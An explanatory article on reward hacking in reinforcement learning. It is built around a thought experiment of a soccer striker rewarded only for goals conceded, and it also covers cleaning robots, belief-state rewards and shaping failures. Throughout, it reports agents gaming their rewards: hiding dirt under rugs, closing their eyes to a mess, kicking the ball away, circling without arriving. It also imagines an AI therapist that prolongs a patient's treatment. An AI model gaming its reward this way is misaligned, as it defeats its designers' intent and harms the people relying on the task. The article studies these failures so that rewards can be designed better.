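# Reward hacking when the reward is an imperfect measure of the task, with the example of a soccer striker rewarded for preventing goals

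## What an imperfect reward is, and the striker rewarded for preventing goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reward hacking is a failure in which the program earns a high reward but does the task badly. This usually happens because engineers can seldom measure the task itself, so they reward something close to it that they can measure. The program then learns behaviour that raises that measure at the expense of the task.

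Many researchers call much the same thing specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute the fault to the description of the task rather than to the learning algorithm. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), however, uses "reward hacking" only for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for the exploitation of a flawed task after release.

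### The training loop

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates reinforcement learning with a home robot that learns to put away a mug. In a simple version, the robot's camera supplies a view of the kitchen, the control program picks a movement, and the arm carries it out. The designer's code then returns a number, positive when the mug gets closer to the sink and negative when it breaks. A learning algorithm adjusts the control program to make movements that led to high numbers more likely, and the cycle repeats. After enough repetitions, the robot puts mugs in the sink. No one explains to the robot why an owner would want them there, so the designer can convey what matters only through that number.

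The system that chooses the actions is the agent. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and the policy is what training changes. Designers divide the agent's experience into episodes, such as one attempt at the mug or one soccer match. The total reward that a policy collects over an episode, on average, is its return. In symbols, if r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T are the rewards at each step of an episode, the return of a policy π is

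J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where E stands for the average over everything chance might do. Training searches for a policy with a high J.

Two rewards can go into that formula. The true reward is the score the designer would give if they could measure task performance fully. The proxy reward is the measurable score the agent trains on. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy return but does poorly on the true reward. A designer who wants a clean house with everything where it belongs might reward a robot for minimising visible clutter. As Dharna and colleagues point out, such a robot could hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Hiding an item earns as much reward as putting it away, and is probably less work.

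Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition requires only that such a change be possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that this leaves open whether the policy that training actually produces will do good or harm.

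### Goals that an agent can only partly observe

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists several sources of reward hacking, the first of which is partially observed goals. Most reinforcement learning systems rely on the assumption that the agent experiences its reward directly, as a chess program does when it wins. Tasks in the physical world seldom fit this assumption, because the agent has to bring some part of the world into a certain state and can confirm that state only through imperfect perception. Designers therefore often have to reward a partial measure of performance, since no perfect one is available.

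"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a fictional robot that cleans an office. The task is to keep the office clean, but the robot's camera gives it only a partial and imperfect view of the room. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can earn full reward by shutting off its camera. It could also cover a mess with something opaque, or hide from people who would tell it about new messes. Rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans up creates a different problem, because it can then earn more reward by making more messes.

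In principle a designer can avoid this. Amodei and colleagues note that there is always some reward, written purely in terms of the agent's actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective. It uses a belief state, which assigns a probability to every condition the office might be in, given all that the robot has seen and done. The reward is the true reward averaged over those probabilities. If the robot sees three messes and then shuts its eyes, a reward of minus one per visible mess rises from −3 to 0. The belief-state reward stays at about −3, because shutting its eyes gave the robot no evidence that the messes had gone. But this reward depends on the whole history of observations, and computing it takes a good model of how offices get dirty and clean. Designers go back to counting visible messes because, as Amodei and colleagues write, such rewards are often "prohibitively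 hard to use in practice".

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, based a small experiment on the fictional robot. The room is a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or lay a rug over it. A sensor counts the cells where it detects no dirt, so the count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin. Osei trained a neural network for 500 episodes on the sensor's count, with a small extra reward for moving towards its next target. The final policy put rugs over two of the dirty cells and reached a count of 23, but delivered no dirt to the bin.

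Nobody steered the agent towards the rugs. Random trial and error finds them much sooner than it finds an honest delivery, because covering dirt takes one action and delivering it takes several. The longer route also scored no higher on the sensor. When Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, the one that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 deliveries, and the one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The trained agent saw only one layout, and Osei built the gap between sensor and task on purpose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can find such a gap, but it doesn't show how often designers leave one by accident.

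### The striker

Soccer raises the same difficulty when an engineer has to reward one player rather than the whole team. Suppose the engineer is training a striker to help the team win. The striker's contribution is hard to measure. A run that pulls two defenders out of position may let a teammate score, and most good runs don't lead to a goal. But goals conceded are easy to count, so the engineer rewards the striker for preventing them, subtracting one point each time the team concedes.

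In this thought experiment, the engineer has in effect given the striker a reward that is normal for a goalkeeper. Unity's *Example Learning Environments*, a set of practice tasks from the maker of a game engine, includes a match of two strikers against a goalkeeper. The strikers get +1 when the ball enters the opponent's goal, and the goalkeeper gets −1 when it enters the net behind them. (Each side also has a term of 0.001, which encourages the strikers to score quickly and rewards the goalkeeper for holding out.) Yaghoobzadehtari, Owusu Adomako and Paidar (2019), in *Elaborate Operational Requirements to Address Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a striker and a goalkeeper on Unity's platform to study reward hacking.

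Even for a goalkeeper, counting goals may not be enough. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes a reward that developers designed with a professional goalkeeper. It mainly rewards saving goals, but the developers added one term to keep the agent near the middle line and others to discourage needless movement. The simulated goalkeeper never tired, and could exploit that to save more shots than a human player, who has to conserve energy.

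The striker table illustrates the example with invented numbers. Each row shows one way the striker might play and how many goals the team would score and concede in an average match. The true reward is goal difference, and the proxy is the negative of goals conceded.

| Way of playing | Goals scored | Goals conceded | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
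| Chases the ball | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Attacks normally | 1.6 | 1.2 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Tracks back | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Camps in own penalty area | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Kicks the ball out of play | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The proxy improves with every row. Over the first three rows the true reward also improves, from −1.0 to +0.4, because a striker who attacks well keeps the ball at the far end of the pitch, where the opponents cannot score. An engineer who had watched only beginners and ordinary strikers could reasonably trust the count of goals conceded.

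After the third row, proxy return and goal difference diverge. A striker who tracks back to help the defence reduces goals scored by 0.4 and goals conceded by 0.3, which is nearly an even trade. Camping in the penalty area reduces goals scored by another 0.9 but goals conceded by only another 0.3. The reward contains no term for scoring, so training favours preventing goals no matter how many fewer the team scores. If training runs long enough to find the highest proxy return in the table, the striker learns to kick the ball out of play whenever it comes near, as in the last row, although the task called for the behaviour in the third. Measured by goal difference, this striker is worth the same to the team as one who merely chases the ball, at −0.4 each, even though its proxy return is a whole goal per match higher.

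Goal difference is a stand-in for what the team wants, which is to win. A team that wins one match 5–0 and loses the next four 0–1 has a goal difference of +1 and four defeats. The table also doesn't show that a team leading 1–0 with two minutes left may do well to kick the ball out of play. Unity's two-against-two soccer task gives +1 for a goal (less a penalty for the time taken) and −1 for conceding, which is close to goal difference and so is also a stand-in for winning. One could look for a better measure, but treating goal difference as the "true" reward is good enough to show the fault in counting only goals conceded.

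### Failures that resemble reward hacking

A striker can play badly for reasons unrelated to what the engineer measured, most obviously lack of skill. The wandering striker has not yet learned to play. It has the worst true reward in the table, but it also has the worst proxy reward, so it is not reward hacking.

The proxy return is worth checking even when a case sounds like reward hacking. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) describes a striker in a simulation of RoboCup, the robot soccer competition. An ordinary learning algorithm trained the striker on rewards that included some for moving to the ball and for dribbling. It learned to collect those rewards but hardly learned to score, averaging 1.7 goals over the evaluation episodes, compared with 74.3 for a striker trained by the paper's own method. The paper treats this as a misspecified reward, and the easy rewards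 for dribbling clearly did harm. But the first striker also did badly on the proxy, with an average reward of −0.3 compared with the second's 6.3, so it was not hacking by the definition used here. Its training had stalled on small rewards before it learned to earn the larger ones for scoring.

Tampering is closer to reward hacking, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the word only for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward, not for mere gaming of a reward function. The agent might alter the program that computes the reward or corrupt the information that reaches that program. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead makes reward hacking the general term for both gaming and tampering. Skalse and colleagues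 also count tampering as a special case of hacking. They find the boundary somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering if the description of the environment recorded its effects.

The line between an imperfect measure and tampering can be blurry. Amodei and colleagues use a robot that closes its eyes as an example of an imperfect measure, but closing its eyes also corrupts the information that feeds the reward, which comes close to tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. The striker is a clearer example of an imperfect measure. It kicks the ball into the stands, the scoreboard correctly shows few goals conceded, and the reward is computed as the engineer intended. A striker that tampered would interfere with the scoreboard, and adding goals scored to the reward wouldn't fix that, though it would help with the striker that kicks the ball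 into the stands.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which it earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it equally well by learning to get the coin or by learning to go right.

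The measured reward helps distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward hacking. An agent that hacks its reward keeps scoring well while doing the task badly, whereas an agent whose goal misgeneralizes under a correct reward scores worse as it does the task worse. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward as it went. They distinguish this from a simple loss of ability, which they produced by flipping the agent's view upside down, causing it to get stuck near the top of the map.

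The remedy differs as well. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, without changing the reward. A striker trained on goal difference could need a similar remedy. If it attacked the right-hand goal in every training match, it might learn to send the ball to the right. When the teams changed ends at half-time, it would then use the same skills to score own goals.

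A flawed reward and a misgeneralized goal can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. The striker rewarded for preventing goals may have learned to kick the ball toward the touchline. On an indoor pitch with walls, it may keep aiming there even though the ball rebounds to an opponent.

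## Choosing what to measure when the task itself cannot be measured

The engineer in the soccer example counted goals conceded because the striker's contribution was hard to measure. Designers can score a few tasks exactly. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where the reward can be 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for any other. Most tasks outside games are harder to score.

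### Why the task escapes measurement

Part of the outcome may be impossible to observe. A striker who chases a defender into a hurried pass has helped the team, but the scoreboard doesn't record it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, without knowing which. If its task is to reach the seventh floor, it can't confirm on its own that it has succeeded.

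The outcome may also come late. A match result comes only after 90 minutes of running and passing, and it doesn't show which runs mattered. Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder succeeds only if the patient is still free of compulsions long after the sessions end.

In a team, the outcome depends on several agents. A striker shares responsibility for every goal, scored or conceded, with ten teammates. In a warehouse, a robot that stacks boxes badly slows down the robot that loads the truck, so the delivery time depends on both.

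Some outcomes are a matter of judgement. A game studio wants a simulated soccer player to look human and be fun to play against, but the game engine can't compute either quality. A program also can't easily decide whether a summary of a long report is fair.

Finally, checking may take too long. A coach could watch and grade a striker's matches, but not the thousands that an agent may play in training. Amodei and colleagues describe the same problem with an office-cleaning robot. The designer would like to know how happy the user would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. That would take too long for every training attempt, so the designer instead checks whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

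A bigger budget buys more inspections, and patience deals with delay. Neither helps when no sensor records the outcome at all.

### A reward for justified belief

In theory, a designer can reward an agent even when the outcome is hidden, by using the belief-state reward that Amodei and colleagues mention. Kaelbling and colleagues explain in detail how to construct it.

Suppose that the room is either clean or dirty, and that the true reward is 1 for each step on which it is clean. The robot has looked around, and the evidence justifies a probability of 0.2 that the room is clean. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A proxy reward of 1 for each step on which the robot sees no mess gives full marks to a robot that closes its eyes: 10 points over ten steps. The belief-based reward is the true reward averaged over the possible conditions of the room:

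ρ = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

Over the same ten steps that comes to 2 points.

Closing its eyes doesn't help the robot because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The rule multiplies the old probability of each condition by the chance of the new observation under that condition, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With its eyes closed, the robot is certain to see no mess whether the room is clean or dirty, so the probability that the room is clean becomes

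0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2,

which is what it was before. With its eyes open, seeing no mess is real evidence. If the camera misses a mess one time in ten, the probability becomes

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71.

Looking alone doesn't increase the robot's expected reward either. The robot will see no mess only 28% of the time, which raises its belief that the room is clean to 0.71. Otherwise it will see the mess and its belief will drop to 0, so the expected belief is still 0.28 × 0.71 ≈ 0.2. Cleaning does increase the expected reward, because if one pass with the vacuum cleans a dirty room three times out of four, the belief rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8.

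Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, since the agent seems to earn reward for "merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so they equal the real probabilities, and the reward for belief equals the expected true reward.

The argument depends heavily on the model being correct. Suppose the designer forgot that the robot can close its eyes, so the model assumes they are open whenever the robot sees no mess. The belief then rises from 0.2 to 0.71 on the first step with its eyes closed and to 0.96 on the second, and the robot again earns reward for shutting its eyes.

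The reward needs the whole history because a dark image looks the same whether the robot closed its eyes on three messes or on a spotless room. No reward computed from the current image alone can be right in both cases. Similarly, a view of bare floor may follow vacuuming, and a view of a neat rug may follow hiding the dirt. The belief condenses this history into a set of probabilities, which a program has to update at every step. The update requires the probability of each view in each condition of the room, the effect of each action, and how the room changes on its own. For example, if people dirty a clean room with a chance of 5% per step, an idle robot's justified belief that the room is clean falls from 0.2 to about 0.12 after ten steps.

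Real rooms have far more than two conditions. The room in Osei's experiment had 25 cells, each of which could be clean or dirty, so it had 2²⁵ possible conditions, or about 34 million. Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact planning method became impractical beyond about 15 conditions and 15 possible observations.

Faster computers don't remove the difficulty. When the world is fully visible, the computation needed for planning grows no faster than the fourth power of the problem's size, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026). When the planner sees only part of the world, even deciding whether some strategy can reach a given total reward in a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete (*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPS*, 2026). This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable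 amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

These are worst-case results, and approximate methods do better in practice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) says that several decades of research have produced approximate planners that can handle problems of useful size. But the four planners it names all need a model of the world or a simulator. A designer who has a simulator can usually read the true state from it during training, and so has less need for a reward for belief.

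Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward can exist without being much help to the designer. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a designer could write a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed exactly that policy. A doctored camera view could not produce this reward. But a designer who knew the policy could program it directly and skip the training.

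They find belief-based rewards more useful, provided that the observations sometimes reveal progress on the task and the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Beliefs are hard to read when they are encoded in a trained network. One network might encode 90% confidence in a condition as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward written for one network would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other.

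For the striker, the equivalent reward would be the probability that the team wins, given everything that has happened in the match so far. To compute it, the engineer would need a model of how the other 21 players respond to each run and pass.

### Cheaper substitutes

Engineers therefore settle for something easier to compute. The table gives rough judgements of six common choices.

| Substitute | Soccer example | Cost | Delay | Coverage of the task | Ease of gaming |
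|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Match result | Low in simulation, high on a real pitch | A whole match | Broad, but blurs one player's part | Hard |
| Correlated count | Goals conceded | Very low | Minutes | One side of the game | Easy once the agent plays in unusual ways |
| Sub-goal | Bringing the ball into the penalty area | Low | Seconds | One step towards scoring | Easy if the agent can repeat it |
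| Automatic test | Check that the striker passes to an unmarked teammate | High to write, low to run | Seconds | Only the situations tested | Easy outside those situations |
| Human rating | A coach grades each match | High every time | Hours or days | Broad, within what the coach notices | Moderate |
| Reward model | A model predicts the coach's grade | High at first, then low | Almost none | Whatever the grades covered | Easy where the model had few examples |

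Measures that take little time and effort tend to be easy to game, which is a problem because training needs a great many measurements. A reward model, trained on human judgements to predict how good a behaviour is, is meant to score a wide range of behaviour with little effort per episode. But Van Roy warns that in complex environments, people may have to compare so many long stretches of behaviour to train it that the effort becomes too great. A reward model can also inherit the raters' mistakes.

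A designer doesn't have to pick only one measure. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the agent a few evaluations that take a lot of effort and letting it learn which easily collected signals predict them, and under what conditions. A cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to the result of a detailed inspection, and that visible dirt is a guide that is even easier to check. Sweeping a mess under the rug would then gain the robot nothing, because these signals would no longer predict the result of the inspection, which is what counts. This argument is sound as long as the inspector looks under the rug.

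### Treating a means as an end

Designers usually choose a count or a sub-goal because it leads to something they want. A chess player protects the queen because that helps to win the game, but would sacrifice it for checkmate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a reward function rewards such a means as an end.

They distinguish the reward of a state from its value. The reward r is what the state is worth in itself. The value V* also counts what the state leads to: it is the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average if the agent acts in the best possible way. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if

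c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. The constants c (which must be positive) and k are there because stretching a reward, or adding the same amount to it everywhere, doesn't change which policy is best.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, with reward 0. From there it can try to move to a halfway state, with reward −1, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the halfway state it can either stay for any number of steps or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step.

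When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stops at the halfway state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. But the halfway state's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because the goal is only one step away.

Now let the designer conflate the two by just 5%, so β = 0.05. With the value of the common state set to 0, the proxy reward of the halfway state becomes

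0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 ≈ 3.9,

while that of the goal stays near 100. Full circuits now earn about 104/102, or 1.02 per step, and waiting at the halfway state earns 3.9. An agent trained on this proxy will go halfway and stop. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 is enough.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, however slight the conflation, every policy that is best under the proxy earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

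Rewarding an agent for the means to an end leads it through the same states that a person would pass through, and can speed up learning. But the agent can linger in those states. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment risky: the agent cannot reach the highly rewarding states often, and it can return at will to states that are promising but of little value in themselves.

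Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect that real reward functions will seldom fit their definition exactly. But they give an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward was high for climbing, and it stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist whose reward is learned from transcripts of professional sessions. Persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, and the therapist can repeat this step indefinitely, whereas a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward.

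Learning the reward from people doesn't avoid the problem. When people choose between two clips of behaviour, they partly judge where each clip is heading, but the usual learning method assumes that they judge only what happens within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function up to a constant, which is conflation with β = 1.

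Preventing goals is also a means to winning. The striker can delay the next goal against the team again and again by kicking the ball out of play, even though the team can win the match only once. The engineer's error is larger than the slight conflation in the theorem, because the proxy leaves out goals scored and rewards only this means instead of winning.

### What soccer researchers have rewarded

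One way to avoid judging the striker alone is to reward the whole team. Balch, in *Integrating Learning with Motor Schema-Based Control for a Robot Soccer Team*, compared shared and individual rewards in a simulator with four robots a side. Each robot learned whether to move to the ball, get behind it or drop into the back of the field, depending on whether it was already behind the ball. Under the shared reward, every robot got +1 when the team scored and −1 when it conceded. These rewards add up over a game to the goal difference, which Balch also used to measure performance. Under the individual reward, only the robot closest to the ball got the +1 or −1.

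Both kinds of team played a fixed, hand-written opponent in ten trials of 100 games. The teams with the shared reward won by an average of 6 to 4, and those with the individual reward lost by the same average score. All ten individually rewarded teams ended up with four identical forwards, while all ten teams with the shared reward had one forward and the rest in midfield or defence. Balch suggests that a defender under the individual reward would often be near the ball when the opponents scored but never when its own team did, so the reward gave no robot an incentive to defend.

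Robots with the shared reward did, however, take longer to settle on a policy. After 100 games, they were still changing their policies about 0.25 times per game, compared with 0.05 for the others, probably because the score depends only loosely on what any one robot does. The experiment is also much simpler than real soccer, with only two situations and three skills. It is still fairly direct evidence that a team can do worse with a reward that seems to give credit more precisely.

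Other researchers give each role its own reward. In the two-a-side soccer task in *Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Critics* (Cao and Lin, 2020), the striker gets +1 for a goal scored and −0.1 for a goal conceded, and the goalkeeper gets −1 for a goal conceded and +0.1 for a goal scored. The two rewards add up to 1.1 times the goal difference, so the pair has a sensible objective even though each reward is lopsided.

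The striker table shows what would happen if an engineer swapped them by mistake.

| Way of playing | Goal difference | With the striker's reward | With the goalkeeper's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders | −1.0 | 0.62 | −1.72 |
| Chases the ball | −0.4 | 0.95 | −1.39 |
| Attacks normally | +0.4 | 1.48 | −1.04 |
| Tracks back | +0.3 | 1.11 | −0.78 |
| Camps in own penalty area | −0.3 | 0.24 | −0.57 |
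| Kicks the ball out of play | −0.4 | 0.05 | −0.49 |

With its own reward, the striker does best by attacking normally, which also gives the best goal difference. With the goalkeeper's reward, it does best by kicking the ball out of play, just as it did when the engineer counted only goals conceded, because the extra 0.1 for a goal scored is too small to change the result.

A goalkeeper given the striker's reward would make the opposite mistake. Suppose that when it runs upfield, its team scores 0.2 more goals per match and concedes 1.5 more. The striker's reward changes by 0.2 − 0.15 = +0.05, so the goalkeeper would leave its goal even though the team's goal difference falls by 1.3. Cao and Lin used these rewards to test a learning algorithm and didn't compare them with a shared reward, so their results don't show which is better.

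*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* describes how a goalkeeper was trained for the game EA SPORTS FC 25. The task was partly a matter of judgement, because the goalkeeper had to look like a person as well as save shots. The developers asked a professional goalkeeper which situations human keepers practise, and turned these into short training scenarios. They then asked how a real keeper would act in each one, and derived the reward from the answers.

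Early versions easily beat the game's hand-written goalkeeper, but their jittery movement would have made them less believable and less fun to play against. The developers concluded that smooth movement mattered more than pure performance, so the reward penalises needless movement, which would not tire the keeper. Even so, the final agent moved less smoothly than the hand-written one.

The developers' evaluation also shows that the choice of measure can change which goalkeeper scores higher. On a separate set of 2,000 shots, the trained goalkeeper succeeded 73.5% of the time and the hand-written one 65.6%. On 344 tests of specific situations, such as whether the keeper moves to cover a threatened post, the hand-written goalkeeper did better, by 94.0% to 91.5%. The developers attributed this to the tests, most of which they had designed with the hand-written goalkeeper in mind. They trusted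 the 2,000 shots most because neither goalkeeper had been built around them. But a count of saves does not measure jitter, so they also had people play against the trained goalkeeper and comment on it.

### Questions to ask before accepting a measure

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) presents eight sanity checks for reward functions, applies them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, and finds that several kinds of bad design are common. A few simple questions would have revealed the problem with rewarding a striker based on goals conceded.

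1. Does the designer want this for its own sake? No. A team prevents goals in order to win.
2. What part of the task does the measure leave out? It leaves out goals scored, which are half of goal difference and most of a striker's job.
3. Which behaviour would score highest? In the striker table, it is kicking the ball out of play, at −0.5.
4. What behaviour had the engineer seen when the measure looked reliable? Only beginners and ordinary strikers, and training can take the agent well beyond both.
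5. Who else affects the number? The goalkeeper and the defenders probably affect it more than the striker does, so much of the striker's reward depends on their play.
6. How quickly and cheaply does the number arrive? At once and for nothing, which is probably why the engineer chose it.

It is easy to find the highest-scoring behaviour in a table with six rows. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. A full soccer simulation has no list of every way to play, so the engineer may not find out which one scores highest until the striker has learned it.

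## Turning measurements into a reward

After choosing what to measure, the designer has to decide how many points each measurement is worth and when the agent receives them. Two engineers who both count goals can train very different strikers if one gives points only at the final whistle and the other also gives points for touching the ball.

### Rewarding the outcome or the steps towards it

Rewarding only the outcome stays closest to the task, but it gives the agent little to learn from. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, trained teams of two simulated humanoids whose true objective was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Each player chooses 56 joint movements every 30 milliseconds, so it makes 1,500 decisions in a 45-second training match for a single outcome reward. A beginner that can't yet stand up will hardly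 ever win through its own play.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained the players on a substitute with four parts.

| Part of the reward | Value | When the player gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | +1 | When its team scores |
| Conceding | −1 | When the opponents score |
| Speed towards the ball | The player's speed in that direction | At every step, if it is its team's closest player to the ball |
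| Ball's speed towards goal | The ball's speed towards the opponents' goal | At every step |

The training objective is a weighted sum of the parts:

J = E[Σₖ αₖ (rₖ,₀ + γₖ rₖ,₁ + γₖ² rₖ,₂ + …)].

Here rₖ,ₜ is part k of the reward at step t, and αₖ is its weight. The discount factor γₖ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γₖ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (three seconds in this simulation) counts for about 37% of its value.

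Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. A beginner can earn the two speed rewards within seconds, long before it can score. But it can also earn them without playing well. During the first 24 hours of training, both teammates increasingly crowded around the ball. They only later learned to divide the work, with one controlling the ball while the other moved upfield for a pass.

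The reward weights could easily have been wrong, so Liu and colleagues used match results to adjust them. They trained 16 players at once, each with its own reward weights, and rated them by their wins and losses against one another. Occasionally, a low-rated player received a copy of another player's network and a slightly altered mixture of the two players' reward weights. Weights that led players to chase the ball but lose matches would therefore tend to be replaced. This safeguard needs a true objective that a computer can score. It also needs a lot of computing; the players trained for 80 billion steps, which took six weeks.

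Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, counts this use of an unshaped score to supervise a shaped one among the few safe forms of shaping. Knox's general advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". For example, suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a goal cell as fast as possible. If it loses one point for every step until it arrives, the shortest path gets the highest score. If it instead gets one point for each step towards the goal and nothing for other steps, it scores more by stepping back and forth forever, because it would stop getting points once it arrived.

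Designers often ignore this advice. Of the 19 publications on self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 shaped the reward, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. Knox's group studied eight of these in full, and none stated which terms were shaping and which measured the outcome.

### Touching the ball and riding in circles

A soccer story about reward shaping that recurs throughout the literature goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) says that a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, says only that an agent might learn to do this.

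Simple arithmetic shows why vibrating would be attractive. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and a touch only 0.01, so that a hundred touches equal one goal. A robot that touches the ball five times a second for a minute earns

5 × 60 × 0.01 = 3,

as much as three goals. Over a 90-minute match it would make 27,000 touches and earn 270.

The engineer might try making the touch reward smaller. In the striker table, normal attacking scores 1.6 goals per match, and suppose it also involves 60 touches. For this to earn more reward than making 27,000 touches and scoring no goals, each touch must be worth less than 1.6 / 26,940, or about 0.00006 of a goal. The 60 touches in a normal match would then be worth only 0.004 of a goal, and a beginner would probably learn little from them. So if an agent can repeat a rewarded action this quickly, almost any reward large enough to help it learn is also large enough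 for it to exploit.

Another option is to give the reward only once. Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, did this in a two-a-side simulation. For a match that can last 1,000 steps, their formula gives a player 100 points when its team scores and about 10 only the first time it gets within kicking distance of the ball. After that, the player gains points as the ball moves towards the opponents' goal and loses them as it moves back, so moving it back and forth gains nothing. The player also loses 0.1 points at each step, so wasting time this way lowers its total.

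The bicycle story concerns Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, who trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They report that they solved the task, but later writers mostly cite the work for a failure. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the agent received a reward for moving towards the goal and found that it could ride in small circles forever without arriving. (The same passage mentions an agent in a racing game that kept crashing into obstacles instead of completing the track.)

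Riding in circles earns points if the agent is rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalised for moving away. Suppose each metre of approach earns 0.01, reaching the goal earns 1, and the goal is 100 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1 + 1 = 2. On a circle 10 metres across, the bicycle gets about 10 metres closer during half of each lap and moves back during the other half, so each lap earns about 0.1. After about 20 laps, the circling agent has earned as much as one that rode straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

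In another explanation, from Brown University lecture slides (2024), the extra reward was for balancing. This reward could add up to more than the reward for arriving, and if turning towards the goal risked a fall, the agent would do best to keep circling. The accounts differ on what the designers rewarded, so the story is more useful as an illustration of how shaping fails than as evidence of what happened in 1998.

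Designers still use rewards of both kinds. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many weighted reward terms for a robot bicycle, including a constant reward of 2 for "continuous forward driving". The robot could collect that constant while riding in circles. Other terms encourage it to ride where it should, with up to 3 for keeping the right speed and up to 1.5 for turning at the right rate.

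### Rewards that cancel around a loop

The vibrating robot and the circling bicycle both return again and again to the same state, with a profit each time. A method called potential-based shaping removes the profit. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

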